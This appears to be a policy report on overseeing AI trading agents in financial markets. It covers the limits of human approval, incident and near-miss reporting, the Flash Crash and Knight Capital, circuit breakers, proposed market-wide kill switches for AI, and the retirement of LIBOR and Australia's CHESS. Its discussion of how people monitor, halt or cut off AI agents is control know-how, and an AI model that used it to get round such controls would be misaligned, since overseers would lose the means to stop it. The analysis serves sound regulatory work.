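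A reinforcement learner that trades shares is not a high-risk system under the AI Act, even if its mistakes could move the whole market. It does fall under MiFID II, which defines algorithmic trading by what a program decides rather than how it works. MiFID II therefore also covers trading agents built on language models, even though it predates the current wave of AI. Its testing rule is hard to apply to learning systems. A firm has to test a program before first using it and before any substantial update. A program that keeps learning while it trades is always changing slightly, so the firm has to decide how much learning amounts to a substantial update.

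### Can a person approve every action?

Human approval lets somebody see each of an AI agent's actions before it happens, but it takes a lot of staff time when the agent acts often. If an agent made 5,000 payments a day and each took 30 seconds to review, the bank would need almost 42 hours of reviewing a day, or six people doing nothing else. If one payment in 1,000 were wrong, they would approve about 999 good payments for every bad one they encountered.

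People are poor at spotting rare errors. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered images resembling airport baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Checking payments is a different task, but the bank's reviewers would have the same reason to expect the next item to be fine.

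Breeden told a central banking conference in summer 2026 that firms probably won't be able to have a person check everything an agent does, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. The FCA still regards human involvement as an important safeguard but warns firms not to rely on it too much, Mondaq (2026) reports. If people keep having to correct a system, the firm should consider changing it.

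The bank could instead have people approve only the 50 largest payments and check a random 100 of the rest, which would take 75 minutes a day. They would find a wrong payment in the random sample only about once every ten days. That is enough to estimate the error rate over several months, but the checks won't stop most small errors. The bank would also need automatic limits and a way to reverse payments.

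### Who has to report a failure?

British regulators can hold a named person responsible even when nobody approved the action itself. Senior managers of financial firms must take reasonable steps to prevent rule breaches in the areas they run, and the FCA can fine them if they don't. According to Mondaq, the FCA's October 2026 document on AI describes it as good practice for these managers to take responsibility for AI risks from the design stage. They must understand enough to oversee and challenge the use of AI, but they don't have to know every technical detail. This gives managers a strong reason to ask questions before a launch, though it may also give them a reason to keep quiet about a failure that nobody outside the firm has noticed.

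Firms already have to tell the FCA about anything it would reasonably expect to be told, which includes serious AI failures. They are less likely to report a near miss, such as an agent that tries to send £10 million to the wrong account but is stopped by a limit. The October document creates no new regulatory expectations, so it doesn't add a duty to report near misses.

Near misses are useful to study because they are more common than disasters and can show a pattern that no single firm would see. If ten banks use the same model and each has one strange incident a year, each may blame bad luck, but a supervisor with all ten reports could see that the model has a fault. American pilots have sent reports like these to NASA since 1976. NASA doesn't enforce aviation rules and removes names from the reports, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty.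 Members of the Bank's AI Consortium suggested voluntary reporting of what AI systems produce, but firms would probably need similar protection for that to work.

European law will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. For providers already subject to equivalent reporting rules, as many financial firms are, the duty covers only breaches of fundamental rights, such as discrimination. It wouldn't cover a trading program that nearly caused a crash.

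International standards could make reports from different countries comparable. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from the G20 countries, made sound practices for financial firms' use of AI a priority for 2026, according to Breeden's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). FSB recommendations are not legally binding, so national regulators will have to put them into effect. Common definitions might be the most useful result, because the FSB reported in October 2025 that a lack of data and standard categories was making it hard for authorities to monitor AI.

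In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the British authorities of taking a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public to potentially serious harm. Its recommendations included AI-specific stress tests. In her reply of 1 April, Breeden rejected the charge and listed the Bank's work, including SS1/23, the AI Consortium, its survey with the FCA and research on herding. She agreed that stress tests are valuable and promised to include AI scenarios in the Bank's existing tests, but she didn't commit to a separate AI test.

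Her list shows that the Bank was paying close attention, but most of the measures on it are for gathering information or offering advice, and few limit what firms may do. Breeden defended this approach by saying that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole system. That was a reasonable judgement on the evidence, but she also wrote that the risks could increase rapidly, and the Bank runs its main AI survey only every two years. It also meets firms regularly, so it wouldn't depend on the survey alone. By the summer, Breeden had moved somewhat closer to the committee's position, telling the conference that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents".

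### Behaviour that no single firm can see

Suppose 20 firms run trading agents built on the same language model, and each firm lets its agent sell up to £50 million of a certain bond within five minutes. A misleading headline appears, and each agent sells £30 million. Together they sell £600 million in a market that can absorb perhaps £200 million without a sharp drop in price. Yet every agent has stayed within its limit, every model may have passed validation, and no manager has an incident to report.

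If order records like those in the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) covered bonds, they would later show that 20 firms sold at once, but not that the firms' agents shared a model. That information is in the firms' model inventories, which don't record orders. If supervisors required firms to use a common code for each underlying model in both sets of records, they could test whether agents with the same model trade more alike than agents with different models.

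Such a comparison could mislead, because firms that choose the same model may also have similar clients and strategies. A supplier's update offers a better test. If ten firms receive a new version in the same week and their orders then become more alike, while other firms' orders don't, the model is probably the cause. The supervisor would need to know which firms switched and when, so contracts that require suppliers to announce changes would also help.

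Even good records describe only what programs have already done. Members of the AI Consortium therefore suggested exercises in which several firms simulate a crisis together, as they already do for cyberattacks. They also thought supervisors should ask whether these programs can be observed, tested and contained across the wider financial system, as well as whether each firm can run its own safely. A joint exercise could reveal that 20 programs would all sell in response to the same headline. But the firms would have to test the programs they actually use, with their current instructions, and repeat the exercise when those change.

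## What can stop an automated market, and does stopping it help?

If 20 programs did all sell on the same headline, somebody might have to stop them. The available controls range from a check on a single order to a halt in trading of all American shares. Regulators designed or redesigned most of the American controls after the flash crash of May 2010.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Worries about Greek debt had made investors nervous all day. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the Dow Jones index of large American companies was down about 2.5%. Traders had also withdrawn many of their offers to buy the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500. Those offers had shrunk from almost $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion. The official account of what happened next is the CFTC and SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, whose summary the blog post *Flash Crash report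 released* (2010) reproduces. (The CFTC, or Commodity Futures Trading Commission, regulates American futures markets.)

At 2:32 a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. A seller who follows the volume can still overwhelm the market, because volume can rise without any new buyers. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would sell about 900 in the next. If fast traders then passed the same contracts back and forth until volume reached 30,000, it would sell 2,700.

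High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long, probably bought the first contracts. They built up about 3,300, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44, and the price fell by about 3% in those four minutes. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, spreading the fall to the share market. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Offers to buy had fallen to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

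Terrence Duffy, the chairman of CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, told the Senate that the price dropped 12.75 points, or about 1.2%, in the last half second before the pause, when several traders sold a total of 1,100 contracts (Duffy, 2010). At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but could not trade, according to the IFM (2011), a training body for the futures industry. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

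Many individual shares had yet to reach their worst prices. Market makers' systems had automatically paused because prices had moved beyond preset limits, and staff had to work out whether the data were wrong and how much their firms had lost. Some firms came back with wider spreads, and a significant number withdrew completely. Others traded by hand but could handle only some of their usual shares, because volume had risen almost tenfold. With so few offers to buy or sell left, some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000, which were placeholder prices that market makers had posted only to meet their duty to quote. By about 3 p.m. most shares were back at sensible prices, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

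CME Group (2010) credited its pause with helping the market recover and urged regulators to require something similar in other markets. The company had an obvious interest in this view, but it is plausible, because the price had dropped largely for lack of buyers and even five seconds is long enough for trading programs to detect a bargain. The market makers' own pauses had the opposite effect. Each pause protected the firm that used it, but together they removed the buyers that sellers of individual shares needed.

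### Who caused it?

The official report put much of the blame on the large sale. CNNMoney (2010) reports that the seller was widely thought to be Waddell & Reed, a fund company in Kansas. It also reports that the company said it was one of perhaps 250 firms trading the contract and had not meant to disrupt the market. The timing partly supports the company's defence, because the program had sold only about 35,000 contracts when trading paused and sold more than half of its order while the price was recovering.

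Still, the program's sale of 35,000 contracts was large enough to matter. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors with longer-term reasons to trade sold more than 80,000 contracts, including those 35,000, and bought about 50,000. Without the program, these investors would have bought more contracts than they sold, if everyone else had behaved the same.

*The Flash Crash*, by Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues, used the exchange's own trading records and found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and traded as they had on the three previous days. But their habit of quickly selling whatever they have just bought, though harmless when buyers are plentiful, does harm when buyers are scarce.

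In 2015 American authorities named another suspect, Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. He had used a program to place large sell orders that he meant to cancel, which made the market look weaker than it was, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. But he had switched the program off at about 2:40, before the steepest fall, and Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin (2017) concluded that he was very unlikely to have caused the crash. Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, had already written in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". His view has held up well, since a nervous market, a badly designed order and thousands of ordinary programs were enough to cause the crash.

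### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in American shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of code it had stopped using nine years earlier, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, used a counter to stop sending smaller orders once it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 engineers moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't check whether Power Peg still worked.

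In July 2012 Knight installed new code in the router to prepare for a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. The new code reused a yes-or-no setting that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the new code, and nobody checked.

From about 8 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server ran the old code. Without the counter, it kept sending orders long after it had filled the customers' requests.

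Knight's engineers looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which left Power Peg running on all eight. Undoing the latest change is often a sensible response to a fault, but it made this one worse. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Stopping the router didn't end Knight's trouble, because the firm still had to get rid of the positions it had built up. It had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold $3.15 billion in 74 others. Knight ultimately lost more than $10 million for each minute the router had run. Within days it needed emergency money from other firms, and in 2013 it merged with a rival.

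Several simple controls could have limited the damage. One account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block orders. Knight's main monitoring tool raised no alarms and didn't display the limits. The router also had no check that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones. In October 2011 Knight had lost almost $7.5 million when staff mistakenly used test data to set real prices, and it had fixed only the system involved.

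Knight's staff also had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a law firm's reading of the case, lists among its lessons the need for controls that halt a system when it malfunctions. Such controls would have helped Knight more than a manual off switch, since its staff spent 45 minutes trying to find out what was wrong.

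### From one order to the whole market

The controls now in use differ in how much they stop.

| | Trigger | Who acts | What stops | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check before sending (US Rule 15c3-5) | An order breaks a limit on size, price or capital, or looks like a duplicate | The broker's software | That order | The firm's other orders |
| Kill function (EU) | An emergency, as the firm judges it | The firm's staff or software | Some or all of the firm's waiting orders | Other firms; positions the firm already holds |
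| Price band (US) | A share gets stuck at the edge of its band for 15 seconds | The exchange that lists it | Trading in that share for five minutes | Other shares, and funds that own it |
| Market-wide halt (US) | The S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous close | All the exchanges | Shares, share options and share-index futures | Currencies, government bonds, foreign markets |

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010, so the rule already applied to Knight. It requires brokers to set limits in advance and block orders that break them, and it requires their chief executives to certify every year that the controls comply. Knight paid $12 million in the first case brought under the rule, according to the SEC (2013).

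A check works only if its limit is sensible and the software enforces it. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of shares but entered the wrong number and created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The other $189 billion went to a trading program, which sold $1.4 billion across Europe before the trader cancelled the order. The software had produced 711 warnings, but the trader could dismiss them all without scrolling down to read them. British regulators fined Citigroup about £62 million in 2024.

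Under EU rules, a trading firm must be able to cancel all its waiting orders on every exchange immediately. It must also know which program, trader or client is behind each order, so that it can cancel one faulty program's orders and leave the rest. Exchanges must also be able to cancel a firm's orders, in case the firm can't.

Price bands, introduced in 2013, block trades far from the recent price, such as the penny trades of 2010. They replaced the pauses for individual shares that the SEC and the exchanges worked on soon after the Flash Crash. Those pauses began only after a share's price had moved by 10% within five minutes, so one bad trade could trigger them. For most large companies, the bands lie 5% above and below the average price of the last five minutes. If the average is $100, nobody can trade below $95 or above $105. If sellers are still offering shares at $95 after 15 seconds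 with no buyers, the exchange pauses trading and then holds an auction. The bands still allow smaller jumps, such as the rise of almost 4% in the thin order book at the start.

A 7% or 13% fall in the S&P 500 halts trading for 15 minutes, unless it happens after 3:25 p.m., and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. In 2010 the first threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow, which the Flash Crash didn't quite reach. The S&P 500 was down about 8.6% at its lowest, so today's rule would have halted trading until about 3 p.m. Most shares had recovered by then without a halt, but a halt would have prevented many of the trades that the exchanges had to cancel.

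### When halts made things worse

On the morning of 24 August 2015, after a sharp fall in Chinese shares, American price bands caused 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and funds. Most of these were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares but trade like a single share. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell as much as 26%, although the index never fell much more than 5%.

The pauses contributed to this gap. A market maker normally keeps a fund's price close to the value of its holdings. If the fund trades at $80 and the shares it holds are worth $100, the market maker buys the fund and sells those shares. But if some of the shares are paused or haven't opened, the market maker can't sell them and doesn't know what they are worth. Many market makers therefore stayed away. The bands then paused some funds again while their prices were recovering. Exchanges later changed their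 rules so that the auction that reopens a share after a pause lasts longer if there are too few buyers or sellers.

China's market-wide circuit breaker lasted four trading days. From 1 January 2016, a 5% move in the main index of Chinese shares stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. On Monday 4 January the index fell 5% in the early afternoon. When trading resumed, the fall reached 7% in about six minutes. On Thursday the index fell 5% within 15 minutes of the market opening, and after the pause the fall reached 7% in about two minutes. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

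A seller has good reason to hurry when a long halt is near. Suppose that selling now costs her an extra *c*, because the price is already low, and that being unable to sell until tomorrow would cost her *L*. If *p* is the chance that the market closes before she would otherwise have sold, she does better to sell now when

$$p \times L > c$$

If *c* is 0.5% of the value of her shares and *L* is 3%, she sells early when *p*, the chance of a closure, is above one in six. Her sale pushes the price closer to the threshold, which raises *p* for everyone else. Economists call this the magnet effect. If the halt lasts only 15 minutes and waiting costs her 0.4%, she does better to wait even if the halt is certain.

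The Chinese rule had two features that make this problem worse. The thresholds were only two percentage points apart, and the second one closed the market for the day. Falls of more than 5% were also fairly common, since the index had closed down by that much on about ten days in 2015. But the circuit breaker doesn't fully explain the falls, because investors were also worried about China's currency and economy, and shares continued to fall later that month with no circuit breaker in place.

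### March 2020 and the research on halts

American stocks fell 7%, the threshold for a market-wide halt, four times in March 2020 as the coronavirus spread. Such a halt had happened only once before, in 1997.

| Date | Halt began | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

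The index never reached the second American threshold of 13%, so there was no repeat of the Chinese rush to the second threshold. A working group of exchanges and other firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and found no significant sign of a magnet effect. The group was partly judging its own members' rules, but the prices support its conclusions. The first two American thresholds are six percentage points apart, and neither closes the market for the day.

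It is harder to show that the halts did any good. On two of the four days, the index ended well below the level at which trading had stopped. A pause can bring back missing buyers, as one probably did in 2010, but the pandemic had given investors good reason to think shares were worth less, and a 15-minute halt couldn't change that. The slide ended only on 23 March, when the Federal Reserve announced that it would buy bonds without a fixed limit.

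The evidence for a magnet effect in individual shares is mixed. David Cho and colleagues (2003) studied Taiwan, where a share's price couldn't move by more than 7% in a day. Prices sped up as they neared the upper limit, but the evidence for the lower limit was weaker. In Spain, where a share that hits its limit goes into a five-minute auction, David Abad and Roberto Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect. This fits the seller's calculation above, because a short auction gives her little reason to hurry.

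Short pauses can cause other problems. Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath (2019) compared price moves that triggered a pause on Nasdaq with similar moves that didn't. The pauses helped traders find a new price, but afterwards spreads were wider and prices more volatile. Hui Chen and colleagues (2024) showed in a theoretical model that a market-wide halt can lower prices and raise volatility well before it happens, because investors know it might.

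The evidence therefore favours short, rare pauses that cover related markets at the same time and end in an auction. There is little evidence for halts that close a market for the day, although the American one, which applies after a 20% fall, has yet to be triggered.

### A kill switch for AI trading

In her June 2026 speech at a European Central Bank conference in Sintra, Portugal, Breeden said that simulations could explore whether markets need new guardrails, "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches", to limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She also asked whether markets with AI agents are already resilient enough and whether agents' goals could include public policy aims. Computer Weekly accurately reported that the Bank was exploring kill switches, but Breeden didn't propose what would trigger one or say who would operate it.

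The American rule halts trading after a 7% fall, whatever the cause. A switch meant for faulty AI would have to distinguish a mistake by many agents from a sensible reaction to bad news, within minutes. It would also have to identify which orders come from agents, and the codes in European order records don't show which model a program uses.

False alarms would be a serious problem. The London Stock Exchange is open for eight and a half hours a day, which makes 102 five-minute periods, or almost 26,000 a year. If the detector raised a false alarm in only one period out of 1,000, there would be about 26 a year. If a real AI meltdown happened once every five years, there would be about 130 false alarms for each real one. Operators would soon learn to wait for more evidence, which would defeat the purpose of a fast switch.

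It is also unclear who could order such a stop in Britain, since an exchange can halt only its own market. The FCA can suspend trading in particular shares or restrict what a firm does, but it would have to name the shares or the firms. European exchanges, including London's, rely mainly on pauses in individual shares, so even an ordinary market-wide halt would be new there. An agent run from New York could still trade American shares of British companies unless American regulators cooperated with the British order.

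A company that supplies the underlying model could stop many agents at once by cutting off access. This might be the fastest method, but it would also disable unrelated services that use the model, such as a bank's chat assistant. The agents' unfilled orders could stay in the market because software separate from the model places them, so exchanges or brokers would have to cancel them.

### What happens to positions, hedges and liquidity

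A hedge is a trade that protects against a loss on another trade. Suppose an agent has bought £50 million of shares and is selling £50 million of index futures to hedge against a fall in the market, but the switch stops it after it has sold £20 million. The firm now has £30 million of unprotected shares, and if the market falls by another 4%, it loses £1.2 million. If 20 firms are in the same position, each will want to sell £30 million of futures when trading resumes, or £600 million in total, so the switch would only have postponed their selling.

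Firms could let people take over from the algorithms, but firms that switched to manual trading in 2010 could keep up with only some of their shares, even though they had traders who still knew how to trade manually.

Switching off agents also withdraws their offers to buy or sell. Whether this helps depends on whether the agents are buying or selling. In these invented examples, amounts are in millions of pounds, and excess selling is the amount sellers offer minus the amount buyers want.

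| | Agents mostly selling | Agents mostly buying |
|---|---|---|
| Agents want to sell / buy | 300 / 140 | 60 / 140 |
| Others want to sell / buy | 100 / 60 | 200 / 60 |
| Excess selling with agents | 200 | 60 |
| Excess selling without agents | 40 | 140 |

If the agents are mostly selling, the switch cuts excess selling from £200 million to £40 million. If they are mostly buying, it raises excess selling from £60 million to £140 million and makes the crash worse. Something like the second case happened in the American stock market in 2010, when market makers' systems paused themselves. A supervisor would need to know the agents' orders at that moment to tell the two cases apart, but American and European order records arrive far too late.

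A better-designed switch could let agents keep their offers in the order book but forbid them to accept anyone else's. An agent could then still buy from people who want to sell, but it couldn't keep selling to lower bids as the price fell. It could still cancel its offers, though, and probably would during a market panic. Another design would let agents only reduce their positions, but then agents that own shares could only sell.

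Pausing all trading for a few minutes seems safer than switching off only the agents. It doesn't require anyone to identify AI orders or find the cause, and no firm is barred from trading while prices fall and its rivals carry on. An auction can then bring buyers and sellers back together. If agents become important in trading, Britain would probably gain more from a short, coordinated halt across related markets than from a switch aimed at AI. A kill function for agents still makes sense inside each firm, because the firm knows what its agent is doing and what it owns.

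### How far the proposal had got

In the April 2025 *Financial Stability in Focus*, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee looked mainly to each firm's own controls to manage the use of AI agents in banks' and insurers' central decisions. Breeden went further in her speech, asking whether the authorities might need a control over the whole market.

The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, returned to the subject on 30 September 2026. *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) presents his remarks as support for a switch, but the wording quoted in *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor* (The National, 2026) is vaguer. Bailey wanted rigorous testing of models before and after firms start using them, lessons from near misses, and "credible points of intervention". He was talking about advanced AI in general and thought regulation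 was the wrong place to start, though it might follow later.

Business Quarter reports that in November the committee called for safeguards to develop as agents gain authority and independence. The committee also expected firms to establish which system began a transaction, on whose behalf, and with what authority. Any switch aimed at agents would need that information. The Bank had also contributed to the Financial Stability Board's 12 practices for responsible AI, which include testing and handling incidents.

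By late 2026 the Bank does not seem to have published a trigger, a design or a legal basis for a market-wide AI switch. The simulations that might inform one were still under way.

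## Have deeply embedded financial systems been replaced, and what did it take?

Retiring a system removes it for good, unlike a halt or a kill switch, which stops it for minutes or hours. Nobody seems to have tried to retire an AI system that a whole market depends on, so the best evidence comes from three older systems: an interest-rate benchmark, a settlement system for shares and a house-buying business.

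### How LIBOR worked

The London Interbank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, was an estimate of what large banks paid to borrow from each other. Every working day, each bank on a panel estimated the rate at which it could borrow a given currency for a given period, such as dollars for three months. The administrator discarded the highest and lowest quarters of the answers and averaged the rest. Lenders around the world used the result to set interest on their loans. A company might pay three-month dollar LIBOR plus 2%, so its interest rate would change every three months.

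Discarding the extremes didn't prevent cheating. Suppose eight banks submit 5.00%, 5.01%, 5.02%, 5.03%, 5.05%, 5.06%, 5.08% and 5.10%. The middle four average 5.04%. If the bank that submitted 5.06% submits 4.95% instead, the administrator discards that figure, but 5.01% moves into the middle four and the average drops to 5.0275%. A bank paying LIBOR on $50 billion would then save about $1.6 million over three months.

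Traders at several banks asked colleagues to skew their Libor submissions, and during the 2008 crisis some banks also submitted low rates to look healthier. British and American authorities fined Barclays about £290 million in June 2012, and other banks paid billions more.

Better supervision could reduce cheating, but it couldn't bring back the lending that LIBOR was supposed to measure. Andrew Bailey, then head of the FCA, gave an example in July 2017. About a dozen banks had submitted rates for one combination of currency and loan period every working day of 2016, but between them they had made only 15 suitable transactions all year.

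By then LIBOR was used in contracts with a total face value of hundreds of trillions of dollars. Most were derivatives, which use the face value only to calculate payments, so the money at risk was much smaller. But ending LIBOR without a replacement would have left parties to millions of contracts unsure what they owed.

### Seven years to retire a number

Bailey announced in the same speech that after 2021 the FCA would no longer persuade or compel banks to submit rates. This gave firms more than four years to prepare.

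American authorities and banks had already chosen the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR) to replace dollar LIBOR. SOFR, which the New York Federal Reserve began publishing in April 2018, measures the interest on actual overnight loans backed by US government bonds. Britain chose SONIA, which measures the interest on overnight borrowing in sterling.

These rates differ from LIBOR in two ways. A borrower with a three-month LIBOR loan knew the interest at the start of each three-month period, but a borrower who pays the average overnight rate knows it only near the end. A later version of SOFR uses futures prices to set a rate in advance. The new rates also leave out most of the risk that a bank will fail, so they are usually lower. To avoid a windfall for borrowers with old contracts, the derivatives industry added a fixed amount to the new rate. For three-month dollar LIBOR, it was about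 0.26 percentage points, the median gap between LIBOR and SOFR over the five years to March 2021. If SOFR averaged 5.30%, a borrower with an old loan would pay 5.56% plus the loan's usual margin.

A fixed amount can't rise in a crisis as LIBOR did. In October 2008, three-month dollar LIBOR stood more than three percentage points above expected overnight rates, which partly compensated banks for their own higher borrowing costs. Some American banks therefore wanted a replacement that would also rise when lenders worried about banks. The FCA opposed these "credit sensitive" rates, and FISD's *FCA Update* shows that the regulator repeated its objection in July 2023. Such rates also tend to share LIBOR's main weakness, which was its dependence on markets with little trading.

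The next problem was old contracts. Many had fallback clauses, but their drafters had only planned for LIBOR to be unavailable for a day or two. Some floating-rate bonds would have kept using the last published rate, effectively becoming fixed-rate bonds for years.

For derivatives, the trade association ISDA solved this with a protocol in October 2020. A firm that signed it accepted new fallback terms for its contracts with every other firm that signed. If 1,000 firms all traded with each other, changing their contracts one pair at a time would take 499,500 negotiations, but the protocol would need only 1,000 signatures. When the dollar panel closed in 2023, most derivatives outside clearing houses moved to the new rates under these terms, according to the FCA. The major clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers, had already converted their own contracts.

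A protocol didn't help with bonds whose interest terms could change only if every holder agreed. New York in April 2021 and Congress in March 2022 passed laws that put a rate based on SOFR into contracts with no workable fallback. Britain kept the LIBOR name but changed the formula. Parliament let the FCA order LIBOR's administrator to publish a synthetic rate, and a second law confirmed that old references to LIBOR included it, so a borrower who had done nothing would still know what to pay. Baxter-Derrington's *Synthetic US dollar LIBOR to cease in September 2024* explains that the dollar formula was the forward-looking version of SOFR plus the fixed amount.

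LIBOR then ended in stages, mostly on the dates in FX News Group's *FCA to require IBA to publish 3-month synthetic sterling LIBOR setting*.

| Date | What ended |
|---|---|
| End of 2021 | Bank submissions for sterling, yen, euros and Swiss francs |
| End of 2022 | Synthetic yen rates |
| March 2023 | Synthetic one- and six-month sterling rates |
| June 2023 | Bank submissions for dollars |
| March 2024 | Synthetic three-month sterling rate |
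| 30 September 2024 | Synthetic dollar rates, the last to go |

The biggest failure was that firms kept signing new LIBOR contracts. A committee of American banks and other firms estimated that contracts using dollar LIBOR grew from about $199 trillion at the end of 2016 to $223 trillion at the end of 2020, although firms had known since 2017 that the rate might end. Regulators gave the dollar panel another 18 months and told American banks to stop writing new LIBOR contracts by the end of 2021. The synthetic dollar rate then added 15 months, but only for old contracts. The FCA warned that it would not continue "simply for the convenience of those who could have transitioned", according to The Trade's *FCA confirms no chance of further Libor extension as September deadline approaches* (2024).

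The FCA kept to the final date, and LIBOR's end caused no crisis. Finding and changing contracts must have been expensive, but the work was spread over thousands of firms and nobody seems to have published a reliable total.

### A number is easier to replace than a trader

LIBOR is an imperfect comparison with a trading algorithm because it only supplied a number used in contracts on certain days, which another formula could also supply. A market maker's program decides whether to buy, and its decision changes what other programs do. Any formula that replaced it would put somebody's money at risk.

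LIBOR's opacity was also different from a neural network's. Anyone could understand the calculation, but outsiders couldn't tell how each bank had arrived at its estimate.

The comparison with LIBOR works better for contracts that name a risk platform such as Aladdin, since the parties could agree to use another platform's estimate and adjust the fund's risk limit. But a fixed adjustment would be less reliable than it was for LIBOR, because two platforms may disagree by 1% about one portfolio and 20% about another.

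### Australia's settlement system

CHESS, the Clearing House Electronic Subregister System, makes sure that buyers of Australian shares get them and sellers get paid. It also records who owns the shares. It does much of this in a daily batch. If a broker's clients buy 10,000 shares in a company and sell 9,000, the broker needs to receive only the difference of 1,000. The system calculates these differences for all brokers, then moves the shares and the money together.

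The exchange company ASX introduced CHESS, its system for clearing and settling share trades, in 1994. Whitfield, Holman and Debelle (2026), in *Inquiry into ASX Group*, a report for the Australian regulator ASIC, note that the rival exchange Cboe handled 18.5% of Australian share trading in late 2025 but relied on ASX to clear and settle it. In March 2020, CHESS, which nobody could quickly replace, came so close to its capacity that ASIC had to direct firms to trade less.

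By then ASX was working on a successor with the American company Digital Asset. The new system was meant to use a distributed ledger, a database that several organisations hold in synchronised copies, as in a blockchain. Brokers could have worked directly from shared records instead of exchanging messages with ASX and updating their own.

After several delays, ASX planned to launch the new system in April 2023. In February 2022 it told investors that the project was "progressing well", although staff had rated it "red", which meant it had serious unresolved problems. The consultancy Accenture reviewed the project that year and found "significant challenges", according to Information Age's *Checkmate*. ASX stopped the project in November 2022 and wrote off about A$250 million. Brokers had also spent money preparing their own software for the new system. ASX later admitted that its "progressing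 well" statement was misleading and agreed to a A$20.5 million penalty, subject to court approval.

The old CHESS therefore had to keep running. On Friday 20 December 2024 it failed to complete its daily batch, and the trades did not settle until the following Monday, so buyers had to wait over the weekend for their shares and sellers for their cash. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which supervises settlement, gave the two ASX companies that run CHESS its lowest rating for managing operational risk, "not observed". The bank's *Assessment of ASX Clearing and Settlement Facilities* (2026) raised this to "partly observed" because ASX had added staff and improved its contingency plans for CHESS, but cautioned that the upgrade did not reflect broader improvement in how ASX manages operational risk.

 

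Whitfield and colleagues found that ASX had for years put short-term financial goals ahead of investment in its systems. More outside scrutiny had not fixed this, because the more than 120 reports about ASX since January 2020 had overwhelmed the company. ASIC ordered ASX to hold an extra A$150 million of capital until it fixed the problems.

For its second, more modest attempt, ASX chose the Indian firm Tata Consultancy Services, which already sold this kind of software, and split the work in two. The new clearing component, which works out what each broker owes, went live on 20 April 2026. FX News Group's *ASX confirms Release 1 of CHESS Project ready to provide clearing services* (2026) puts its cost at about A$125 million, and ASX's *CHESS Release 1 Go-Live* (2026) reports that it processed more than 3.5 million trades that day.

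Settlement and ownership records still ran on the old system in late 2026. WatersTechnology's *ASX CHESS replacement to be delivered in phases* reports that ASX had estimated their replacement would arrive in 2028 or 2029. Until then, the old and new parts have to work together, and ASX has to keep people who understand both. The Straits Times' *Australia’s ASX says ‘turning point’ reached after trading outages* (2026) reports that ASX's chair said at the annual meeting in October that the company had reached "an important turning point". That is plausible for clearing, but the harder work of replacing settlement and ownership records is not finished.

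Similarly, London's stock exchange abandoned Taurus, an ambitious settlement system, in 1993 after spending about £75 million on it. The Bank of England then took charge of a simpler system, CREST, which launched in 1996. Both cases suggest that a deeply embedded system can be replaced even after a first attempt fails, especially if the second attempt is less ambitious.

### Zillow stops buying houses

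Zillow, an American property website, began buying houses in 2018. It used software to estimate their value, made repairs and tried to resell them within months. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, told investors that the business depended on forecasting prices three to six months ahead (Fortune, 2021).

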